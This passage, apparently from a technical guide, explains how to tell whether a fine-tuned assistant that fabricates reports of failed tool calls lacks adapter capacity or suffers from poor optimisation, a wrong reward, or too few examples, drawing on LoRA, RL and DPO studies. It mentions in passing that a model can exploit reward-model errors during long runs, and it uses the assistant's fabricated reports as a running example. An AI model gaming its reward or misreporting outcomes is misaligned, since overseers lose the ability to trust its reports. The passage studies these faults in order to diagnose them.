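Thinking Machines kept α at 32, so the adapter's multiplier shrank as rank increased, and the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. With that scaling, training also starts almost identically at every rank. The first update to the adapter is in effect an average of r terms with the same expected value, so adding terms doesn't change its expected size. The early training curves were so close that the team worried a bug was preventing the rank setting from taking effect. A short sweep over ranks will therefore show little difference even if rank matters later, so the company should run its sweep for as long as its real training.

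Initialising the adapter differently makes it easier to compare with full fine-tuning. If B starts at random values and A at zero, with a constant multiplier, Chen and colleagues predict that the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank and changes with width in the same way as that of full fine-tuning. In most of their experiments, the best rates for the adapter and for full fine-tuning were close. A team could therefore tune the learning rate on an adapter, which takes less compute, and use a similar rate for full fine-tuning.

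### Configured rank and effective rank

Raising the rank gives training more directions of change, but training may make little use of them. Effective rank measures how evenly an adapter spreads its changes. Any weight update can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Dividing each strength by their total gives shares p₁, …, p_r, and the effective rank is

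exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If eight directions have equal shares of the total, the effective rank is 8. If one has 65% and the other seven have 5% each, it is about 3.8, even though all eight are in use.

In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) measured the effective rank of adapters in Qwen2.5-0.5B after training on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. An adapter with a configured rank of 256 had an effective rank of 145. The effective rank was 265 at a configured rank of 512, and 361 at 896, the highest rank those weight matrices allow. A sweep that multiplies the configured rank by 3.5 may therefore multiply the effective rank by only about 2.5.

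At rank 896, a LoRA adapter can represent any change to the matrices it covers, so it has the same hypothesis class as training those matrices directly. Adding a training penalty that encourages a more even spread does not change the class. Yet the three methods fitted the training mixture differently. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 5.64 with direct training, 4.77 with ordinary LoRA and 4.38 with LoRA and a small penalty. Since the class and the data were the same, the differences come from optimisation error rather than approximation or estimation error, though the direct-training figure is from a single run.

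However, effective rank does not measure missing capacity. A behaviour that needs only one direction of change will produce a low effective rank even in a good adapter. A weak direction can also matter if it controls the few tokens that decide the outcome. In Sawada and Goyal's smallest adapters, with rank 4, a stronger penalty made the model use nearly all four directions equally, but training perplexity rose from 6.10 to 6.60. With ordinary LoRA, perplexity fell steadily from 6.10 at rank 4 to 4.38 at rank 512, even as the proportion of the rank in use declined, so the extra directions evidently helped.

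Performance can also get worse as the rank rises. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two RoBERTa language models at ranks from 1 to the full width of the layers, choosing the best learning rate each time. They measured stable rank, which compares an update's total strength with that of its strongest direction. Stable rank grew much more slowly than the configured rank, and accuracy on new cases declined past a point that varied with the task and model. The researchers suspect that larger adapters are harder to optimise, and that LoRA works well partly because it keeps the update simple. The decline could also be estimation error, and comparing training losses would help distinguish the two explanations.

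Extra rank can also make training easier, in which case an improvement looks like proof that the smaller adapter lacked capacity. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, studied when LoRA training can get stuck at a setting that small adjustments don't improve but that isn't the best available. For a single adapted layer, and under assumptions about the curvature of the loss, they prove that no such traps exist if

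r/r* > (2δ/(1 − δ))²

Here r* is the rank of the best solution, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, grows as the curvature becomes less even. If the loss curves three times as sharply in some directions as in others, δ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 4. Suppose the best solution has rank 4. A rank-4 adapter can represent it, but the guarantee holds only above rank 16. If a rank-4 run gets stuck and a rank-32 run doesn't, the gain comes entirely from lower optimisation error. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so an adapter below the threshold may still train well.

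To check whether rank 8 had enough capacity, the company can keep only the eight strongest directions of the successful rank-32 update, which gives a valid rank-8 adapter, and then train that adapter a little further. If the model still rarely fabricates, rank 8 was enough. If it fabricates more often, the result is inconclusive, because the best rank-8 adapter may look quite different from a truncated rank-32 one.

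### Adapting more layers and changing every weight

Two adapters with the same number of weights can have very different capacity. In a Transformer, attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Early users of LoRA adapted only the attention layers. Thinking Machines compared an attention-only adapter of rank 256 (250 million weights) with a feed-forward adapter of rank 128 (240 million weights) on Llama 3.1 8B. The feed-forward adapter did clearly better, and adding attention adapters to it did not improve results further.

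Tan and colleagues found the same order with random tokens, so the content of the training text can't explain it. At roughly equal size, feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters on their tiny model and more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Tan and colleagues warn that the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

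Attention-only adapters learned more slowly even on small data sets, where they should have had enough capacity. Thinking Machines suggests this may be because early fine-tuning depends mostly on the layers with the most weights, and an adapter that covers those layers behaves much like full fine-tuning. A company whose adapter covers only the attention layers should extend it to the feed-forward layers before trying very high ranks. An improvement would show that the old set-up was a poor choice, but not that it would perform badly at its best settings.

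Full fine-tuning should be the decisive test of whether the adapter is limiting the result. O'Neill and colleagues compared it with rank-64 LoRA in 72 matched pairs, across nine models and four business tasks. Full fine-tuning had the same or a lower loss in every pair, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the original model. The average gap in loss narrowed from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. If the company's task is like these, the adapter could account for little of its 12%.

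Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning requires tuning the learning rate separately for each method, which several published comparisons didn't do. The ratio of LoRA's best rate to full fine-tuning's varies. Thinking Machines fitted a ratio of 9.8 across 14 models, with early signs that 15 works better for runs of under about 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, using short runs and a different learning-rate schedule. Ten times the best full fine-tuning rate is a reasonable place to start searching for the LoRA rate, but the search is still necessary.

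Batch size, the number of examples behind each update, can also make an adapter seem too small. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as Thinking Machines increased the batch size, and a higher rank did not close the gap. The team suspects that training two matrices whose product forms the update is harder than training the original matrix directly. With a batch of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank as training went on. A company using large batches could switch to full fine-tuning, see a clear improvement and wrongly blame the adapter's size. Repeating the comparison with small batches would help it avoid this mistake, and both methods performed best with small batches.

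### How much capacity reinforcement learning needs

In Thinking Machines' experiments with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The team had predicted this because each sampled answer provides so little information. Its method changes the weights in a direction that depends on the answer and the current model, multiplied by a number that depends on how the answer's reward compares with the average. Only that number carries information about which answers the developers want, and it carries at most about one bit if answers are marked right or wrong.

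The training run had about 10,000 problems and 32 samples for each, so it supplied at most

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, so at 2 bits per weight it can store about 6 million bits. That is nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards could provide.

The run reaches the upper limit of one bit per sample only if half the answers are right. If 3.5% are right, as when Qwen2-7B began to learn its one rewarded sentence, the average is 0.22 bits. If none are right, it is zero. A success that occurs once in a hundred attempts provides about 6.6 bits, but the 99 failures provide so little that the average is still below a tenth of a bit. A reward with 16 possible levels could supply up to 4 bits per sample, or 1.28 million bits in the same run, which would still fit. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning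 could extract much more, for example by also training the model to predict what it will observe.

Tan and colleagues tested the argument by planting secret codes in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded. Even for codes that appeared 64 times, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers sampled per code were right. On three-digit addition, where the model was already right 77% of the time, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits of information about its particular training examples, compared with 193 for supervised fine-tuning. So the limit restricts what the model can learn about answers it rarely gives, but the model can still store information about the full content of a rewarded answer it often gives.

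A larger gap in the argument is that counting bits shows how much the model can learn about the target from the rewards, but not how hard the target is to carry out. A single bit could select "prove the theorem" over "write a poem", but no small adapter could make the model follow that instruction unless the frozen model already had most of the skill. Low information content therefore doesn't prove that a small adapter can represent the target. The evidence for that comes from the successful rank-1 runs.

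*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces an extremely small adapter that multiplies a few trainable numbers by fixed random matrices. With 13 trainable numbers, reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. With 120, it raised accuracy to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The reinforcement-learning run drew about 90,000 samples, but the 13 numbers could store only 26 bytes (208 bits) of learned information.

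Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. In another of their set-ups, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from adjusting to the test's format. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and the researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. On six harder mathematics tests, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics averaged 55.0% with about 100,000 trainable parameters, below the 59.5% for full fine-tuning in another team's experiments.

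If the company uses reinforcement learning and the model can already recognise failed calls when asked, these results make a small adapter an unlikely cause. A small adapter is harder to rule out if the model has to learn a new skill, such as noticing that a table has too few rows.

### Moving to a larger model

Switching to a larger pretrained model is a weak test of capacity because it changes many other things too. The larger model has usually learned more in pretraining, behaves better before any fine-tuning and needs fewer examples. The set of functions an adapter can represent also changes, and the new set need not include the old one. Even at the same rank, the adapter has more weights because the larger model's matrices are wider.

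Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trainable parameters, in absolute terms, to come within 5% of their best performance. If a smaller model fails with a given adapter and a larger one succeeds, the smaller model may have needed more change than the adapter could make. Much of the difference would then come from what the models learned in pretraining.

Two studies separate model size from the amount of fine-tuning data. In Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights practised on the same mathematics problems. The results closely followed

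log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N)

where L is the share of held-out problems answered wrongly, D the amount of training data and N the number of weights. E(N) sets the overall level of the curve and k(N) how quickly it falls. Larger models did better on both counts, but k levelled off, with little further gain above about 32 billion weights. A better result from a larger model therefore combines a better starting point with faster learning, and neither is the same as a lower approximation error.

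The same formula fitted Llama 3 models, but at a different level of accuracy. The Llama model with 70 billion weights solved about 50% of the held-out problems, while the Qwen model with 72 billion solved about 59%. Since the two are almost the same size, the gap must come mostly from design and pretraining. A team that compared a small Llama with a large Qwen could easily attribute such a gap to size.

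O'Neill and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from two business tasks, with a single pass through the data. Tripling the examples lowered the loss in every case, and the benefit depended more on the task than on the model's size. Over that fairly narrow range, a larger model did not make up for having too few examples.

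The company can make the test more informative by scoring both models before fine-tuning. Suppose the current model fabricates in 30% of held-out failures before training and 12% afterwards, while a larger one goes from 15% to 6%. The larger model fabricates less often after training, but fine-tuning removed 60% of fabrications in both. Its advantage came from its lower starting rate, so the result gives no particular reason to think the smaller model lacked capacity. If both had started at 30% and the larger one had reached 3%, limited capacity would be a more plausible explanation, although the larger model might instead have learned more from the same examples.

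A flat result across sizes can be more useful than an improvement. For example, the reversal curse persisted in larger models but could be overcome with different training data. If the assistant fabricates equally often at three model sizes, the company has good reason to check its examples and its training score before paying for a fourth.

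## Optimisation failure, tuning and longer training

A larger adapter is the wrong fix if training failed to find good weights for the old one. In the running example, the rank-8 adapter that best fits the training examples would fabricate in 7% of new failed calls, but training returned one that fabricates in 12%. The company can detect such a failure by changing how it trains the adapter, or by comparing the assistant with a model it knows behaves well.

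### How training misses a solution within reach

Training changes each weight by the slope of the loss multiplied by the learning rate. A single learning rate may not suit every weight, even when there are only two. Suppose the loss is 50u² + ½v² and both weights start at 1. The slopes are 100u and v, so at a learning rate of η each step multiplies u by 1 − 100η and v by 1 − η. At η = 0.021, u changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, so training diverges. At η = 0.001, training is stable, but v is still 0.90 after 100 steps. The loss has by then fallen from 50.5 to 0.4, so its curve looks almost flat although v has barely moved. At η = 0.019, close to the highest stable rate, v would have fallen to 0.15 in the same number of steps.

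Optimisers for language models adapt the step size for each weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The company should try several learning rates, each about three times the last, before it draws conclusions from a poor run. The range should suit the method, since adapters usually need about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

Rare cases can also get too few updates. Suppose five of the company's 5,000 examples show a tool returning stale data. One pass in batches of 32 makes 157 updates. At most five of them involve stale data, and each stale example supplies only 1/32 of the average gradient for its batch. Training for more passes, or using those five examples more often, may teach the model to handle them. If it then still fails on new cases of stale data, the cause is probably too few examples rather than too few updates.

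### When every sampled response earns the same reward

Reinforcement learning can stall for another reason. For each prompt, it follows the slope of the average reward:

∇E[r(y)] = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

Each sampled response y changes the weights to make y more likely, in proportion to how far its reward r exceeds a baseline b. Subtracting a constant b does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Many methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and use the group's mean reward as b. If every response in the group gets the same reward, r − b is zero for all of them and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

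Suppose the assistant reports a certain kind of silent failure 1% of the time, and training samples 16 responses per prompt. The chance that all 16 leave it unreported is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, so only about 15% of such prompts give any signal. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used batches of 48 prompts with 16 samples each. If every prompt had a 1% success rate, about seven per batch would give a signal. At 0.1%, nearly half of all batches would contain no signal. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they excluded prompts from the batch average if all their responses received the same reward. This stops those prompts from diluting the others, but it does not help the model learn them.

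Sampling more responses helps only partly. With 64 samples, 53% of prompts with a 1% success rate still give no signal, and each prompt takes four times as much compute to sample. The gradient would be small even with unlimited sampling. Suppose a model has one trainable number, z, and produces the only rewarded response with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when p is 1%. Supervised training on the same response raises log p, whose slope is 1 − p, or 0.99. If we measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, supervised training takes about 6 units to raise p from 1% to 50%, while reinforcement learning takes 108. Nearly half of those 108 units are spent raising p from 1% to 2%.

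This example also suggests another explanation for why Qwen2-7B learned its one rewarded sentence in the experiment and Qwen3-1.7B did not. Reaching 50% takes 34 units from Qwen2-7B's starting rate of 3.5%, but 210 from Qwen3-1.7B's 0.5%. The smaller model might have learned its sentence with a run six times as long, or with a few demonstrations.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. The size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its reward. The constant depends on the network and the response length. The limit holds however far the average reward is from the best possible.

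They then trained small networks without sampling, on classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. For some examples, the network had learned to give the rewarded answer a low probability. Reinforcement learning could not achieve a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but supervised training of the same network quickly reached the maximum. The network therefore had enough capacity, and the failure was an optimisation error.

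Three of the seven text-generation datasets in the study had many prompts for which the reward was low on average and varied little. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. On it, reinforcement learning alone achieved an average training reward of 0.101, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning achieved 0.537. Raising the learning rate for reinforcement learning alone by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 made the result worse, as did methods for making the samples more varied. The supervised stage could be small: with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, the final reward was still 96% of what a full supervised stage gave.

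These results date from 2023 and come from small models such as GPT-2 and T5-base. A later paper from an overlapping team, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. Suppose one reward model scores honest reports 0.9 and fabrications 0.1, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the responses in the same order, but the reward variance is 1,600 times smaller with the second.

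In their main experiment, the team trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, and treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They normalised the rewards so that differences in scale would not affect the results. One reward model ranked responses the same way as the true reward but gave typical responses similar rewards, with a variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with some of these less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Their advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall as the language model exploited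 their errors.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model that the team included on purpose, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

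The variance also depends on the language model, because it is measured over the responses that model is likely to give. A reward model that worked well for the company's previous assistant may give nearly equal rewards to the new one's responses to a prompt. Before training, the company can sample 16 responses to each prompt and list the prompts where the average reward is low and the rewards barely vary. If the assistant later fails mainly on those prompts, poor optimisation is a more likely cause than a small adapter.

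### Preference pairs that stay in the wrong order

DPO always compares two responses, so it doesn't depend on the model sampling a good one, but it can still leave many pairs in the wrong order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 54% after an adjustment for response length, whereas perfect training on the true preferences would typically have given 98%.

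The team also tracked progress during DPO training. When a Pythia-2.8B model reached its lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The starting model's preferences explain much of this. Suppose the log-probability it gives the rejected response is higher than that of the preferred response by c. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has corrected the order only when the loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). If the log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, c is 20. With β = 0.1, the loss on the pair must then fall from 0.693 at the start to 0.127 before the model ranks the preferred response higher.

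The model probably doesn't lack capacity, because it ranked the training pairs much better when training continued far beyond the lowest validation loss. But optimisation error doesn't explain the whole gap either. Validation loss was rising by then, so the model was fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones. The 98% estimate also assumes that developers know what share of people prefer each response, whereas most datasets record one judgement per pair.

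These models are now old, but researchers still study the mismatch between DPO's loss and the final ranking, as in Yang and colleagues' 2026 analysis. Chen and colleagues recommended better starting models and training on fresh responses from the model itself. Training on fresh responses later did better than ordinary DPO in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation task.

DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as Chen and colleagues note, citing several other studies. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log probability. Suppose an honest report falls from 10% to 6% and a fabrication from 5% to 1%. The honest report was twice as likely as the fabrication and is now six times as likely, so the loss falls. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 85% to 93%, and some of them may be worse than the fabrication. If the data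 contain no comparisons with those responses, a better optimiser won't necessarily fix this. The company should plot the probability of the preferred responses as well as the margin.

### Comparing the assistant with a known-good solution

A poor result alone does not show whether training failed to maximise its objective, the score it is meant to raise, or whether that objective was the wrong one. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, teaches a test that can separate these causes. *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of his lecture slides, compares two spam filters. Logistic regression wrongly blocks 2% of genuine messages, while a support vector machine, trained with a different objective, blocks only 0.01% and does better on the measure the developers care about. The developers want to keep logistic regression because it needs less computation, so they score the support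 vector machine's weights on the logistic regression objective. If those weights score higher than the ones logistic regression found, its training failed to maximise its own objective. If they score lower, the objective doesn't match what the developers want.

The comparison works because both filters apply weights to the same features, as Ré points out in *ML Advice*, from a later version of the course. The weights from one filter can therefore be used in the other. For the company's assistant, the known-good model must be another setting of the same rank-8 adapter on the same frozen model. A fully fine-tuned model might score higher because it can represent behaviours that the adapter can't.

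In an example from Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), it is easy to miss the condition that the known-good solution must be in the same class. A human pilot lands a helicopter more smoothly than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. If the human's flight earns a higher reward than the controller's, Ng concludes that the learning algorithm needs work. But the human may be using judgements that no setting of the controller could reproduce, in which case the controller lacks capacity. The condition doesn't matter if the human's flight earns a lower reward, because the reward is then at fault whether or not the controller could have copied the flight.

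The test needs only a solution that behaves better than the current one, which need not be perfect. The company has several ways to get one:

- It can train the same adapter on demonstrations alone, including extra demonstrations of the hard cases.
- It can add an instruction to the prompt that makes the assistant report failures, collect its replies, and train the adapter to give the same replies without the instruction.
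- It can use a better run of the same set-up with a different learning rate or random seed.

The prompted assistant does not qualify, because the instruction is part of its input rather than a setting of the adapter. The company must also check that the new model behaves better on cases outside its training data.

It should then compute the full training score for both models, first on the training cases and then on held-out cases of the same kind:

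| Better score on training cases | Better score on held-out cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good model | Either | Optimisation failed |
| Assistant | Known-good model | Too few examples |
| Assistant | Assistant | A wrong score, a strong KL penalty, or missing or contradictory cases |

Without the held-out column, which is an addition to Ng's test, the company could mistake a memorised training set for a wrong objective. The comparison can also give a lower bound on the optimisation error. The assistant fabricates in 4% of its training cases, so if another setting of the same adapter fabricates in 1% of them, the optimisation error on the training sample is at least 3 percentage points.

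The score must include every term that training used. In the earlier KL penalty example, β is 0.5, the reference model fabricates half the time, and the reward is 1 for honesty and 0 for fabrication. A model that fabricates in 12% of cases earns an average reward of 0.88, while a known-good model that fabricates in 1% earns 0.99. On reward alone, the company would blame the optimiser. With the penalty included, the first model scores 0.717 and the known-good model scores 0.671, so the optimiser correctly followed an objective that favoured the worse behaviour.

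A better score for the assistant shows only that the objective ranks it above one particular good model. Another model might behave well and score higher than both. To check, the company can run the original training starting from the known-good model. If the score rises above the assistant's and the good behaviour survives, the original run missed a better solution. If the fabrications return as the score rises, the objective is the more likely cause.

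The NarrativeQA experiment illustrates this test. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning found weights for the same network that earned more than five times the reward, as measured by the reward function used in training. The test reward was 0.544, compared with 0.116 for reinforcement learning alone, so the better model had not just memorised its training set. The low result came from poor optimisation, since the gain did not require a larger network.

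### Search errors and model errors in translation

Machine translation has a similar test, which applies to the search for the best output instead of the best weights. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, distinguishes search errors, in which the system fails to find its highest-scoring translation, from model errors, in which a worse translation scores higher than a better one.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) counted both kinds of error in an English-German translation system. Such systems usually use beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slower search that always finds the model's most probable translation. It can abandon a beginning once it is less probable than a complete translation already found, because adding words can only lower the probability.

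On 2,169 test sentences, beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, produced far worse results. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 2.1, compared with 30.3 for beam search. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. If a correct translation has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08%, so an empty one with a probability of 0.1% is more probable.

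The system therefore had both faults, and its search errors masked its model errors. The same combination can occur in fine-tuning. If fabrications increase after the company improves the optimiser, the old optimiser may have been too weak to fully optimise a bad reward.

Applying the test to individual outputs also takes less work, because it doesn't require another model. The company can take 100 fabrications, write an honest report for each, and score both with the reward model. If the honest report scores higher in 95 cases, the reward is probably not the main problem there, and the company should look at optimisation, capacity and the KL penalty. If it scores higher in only five, the company should fix the reward first.

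### Longer training as a test

Extending a run is the simplest test of whether training had finished. If the training loss keeps falling and the assistant fabricates less on new cases, the earlier run stopped too soon. The size of the improvement is a lower bound on what was left to gain.

A flat loss curve is harder to interpret. Ng warns in his slides that it is often very hard to tell from the objective whether training has converged. In the two-weight example, the loss had fallen by 99% while one weight was still far from its best value. Many runs also reduce the learning rate towards zero by a planned final step, which flattens the curve even when the model could still improve. The company should repeat the run with a longer schedule, or restart from the last checkpoint at a higher learning rate. If the loss drops again, the training settings caused the plateau. If several well-tuned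 runs stop at the same level, limited capacity becomes more plausible, but contradictory labels or a KL penalty could also be the cause.

Some training curves stay flat for a long time and then improve quickly. In the one-number example, reinforcement learning took 51 units to raise the success rate from 1% to 2%, but only 13 to raise it from 50% to 90%. A team that stopped after 50 units would think the model couldn't learn. The number of successful samples is a better measure to watch than the average reward, because a rise from 10 to 20 successes per 1,000 samples is detectable while the average still looks flat.

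In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues greatly improved a small model through a long training run. According to Khatri and colleagues, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours. The model rivalled larger models on some benchmarks, so a comparison after a shorter run would have overstated the effect of model size. Liu and colleagues also used a KL penalty, periodic resets and controls on the variety of responses to keep training stable, so the gain did not come from longer training alone.

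### Separating final level from speed

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict where a long reinforcement-learning run would end. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mainly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, and they fitted the results with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

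Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting success rate and A the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 80% at twice C_mid. Two runs can therefore have very different success rates early on and still approach the same level.

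The method predicted some very long runs well. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Across three runs of a smaller experiment, A varied by about 0.02 either way, so a smaller difference in A between two methods could be due to chance.

A also depends on how the model is trained, so it does not measure the model's capacity. In one comparison, a change in numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 for the same 8-billion-weight model, so 0.52 had understated the model's limit by at least 9 points. Before the change, the program that sampled responses and the program that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which distorted the updates. Calculating the final layer more precisely in both programs reduced the discrepancy.

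Larger batches also raised the fitted level, although smaller ones often looked better early in training. Allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final level. This improvement is less clearly due to optimisation, since a model allowed to write longer responses has more behaviours available to it. A much larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

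The causes of a low plateau can also depend on one another. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings and then reversed them one at a time, most reversals affected the speed of learning more than the final level. With the other settings in place, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. A company that changes one setting and sees no improvement therefore can't rule out that setting as a cause in its original run.

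The follow-up *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more computation than most teams have available. It compares the formula above with a simpler one in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, without levelling off. Both fitted the observed data with an average R² above 0.99. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the observed computation in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning.

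So a good fit to the early part of a run is weak evidence of the final level. With B = 2, the first formula gives 20%, 50% and 80% of the total gain at half, one and two times C_mid. A logarithmic line passes through all three points exactly, but at four times C_mid it gives 110%, while the first formula gives 94%. A team with only those three measurements could not tell whether its run was about to level off.

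### What else changes in a longer run

Longer training usually lowers the loss on the training data, but it also affects other sources of error, such as overfitting, which is why some developers stop training early.

Longer training also moves the model further from its reference model. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses improved together early in DPO training. As the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept improving but the responses got worse. The DPO loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so it would not have shown the problem. In reinforcement learning, a long run also gives the model more opportunity to exploit the reward, and it can make some good responses rarer.

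During a long run, the company should therefore track the KL divergence from the reference model alongside the reward and the true fabrication rate. If that rate starts to rise, the company can use the last good checkpoint as the known-good model in Ng's test, since it belongs to the same model class and takes no extra work to produce.

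## Best-of-n baselines and what they reveal

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. It improves results without changing the model's weights, so poor optimisation during training cannot affect the results. Comparing the fine-tuned model with best-of-n sampling from the starting model therefore helps show whether training made use of what the starting model could already do.

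### The chance of a success among n samples

Suppose the starting model honestly reports a certain silent failure 2% of the time. The chance that 64 independent samples contain no honest report is 0.98⁶⁴, or 27%, so at least one appears 73% of the time. In general, if the success rate on a prompt is p,

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The company would need 149 samples to raise the chance to 95%. Best-of-n does as well as pass@n only if the selector, which scores the responses, always picks a success when there is one.

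The calculation has to be done separately for each prompt. If the model succeeds 4% of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest, its average success rate is still 2%, but its average pass@64 is only 46%. A run of failures also doesn't prove that the success rate is zero, since a prompt with a 4.6% success rate has a one-in-twenty chance of producing no success in 64 samples. Sampling settings can hide a behaviour too. Many teams use top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so a response that needs one of those tokens will never appear, however large n is.

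### The distance from the starting model

Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses, and the size of the change has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection changes the response's probability. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this factor. Under that density, log u averages −1/n, so

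KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If several responses can have the same score, the formula is an upper bound. With the 2% success rate and a checker that marks responses only as right or wrong, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, below the bound of 3.2.

The company can estimate the trained assistant's KL divergence from its own samples and plot both methods on the same axis. On this prompt, a 73% success rate requires a divergence of at least 2.3 nats. If the assistant succeeds 73% of the time at 20 nats, nearly 18 nats come from changes that success did not require, perhaps in length or style. If it succeeds only 20% of the time at 3 nats, it has moved about as far as best-of-64 but learned much less of the behaviour. A higher divergence alone doesn't prove a fault, because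 Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved further than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. They also cautioned against using KL divergence to compare how hard the two methods optimise.

### How to read the comparison

The company should run both methods on the same held-out prompts and measure the intended behaviour directly, as well as the reward.

| Best-of-n from the starting model | Trained model, one sample | Explanation supported |
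|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Poor optimisation or a strong KL penalty, though capacity may also be too small |
| Fails | Fails | The starting model rarely or never produces the behaviour, n is too small, or the selector is poor |
| High reward, misses the target | High reward, misses the target | A wrong score |
| Fails | Succeeds | Training went beyond what n samples could find, so the adapter had enough capacity for these cases |

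If best-of-n succeeds but the trained model fails, the company should repeat the comparison on training prompts. If the trained model succeeds on these but not on new prompts, it probably had too few examples. If it fails on both, the known-good solution test can help distinguish an optimisation failure from a fault in the training score.

If both methods fail, more reinforcement learning from the same starting point is unlikely to help, because the model will rarely produce a success to reward. A few demonstrations, or best-of-n sampling from a larger model, would be a better next test.

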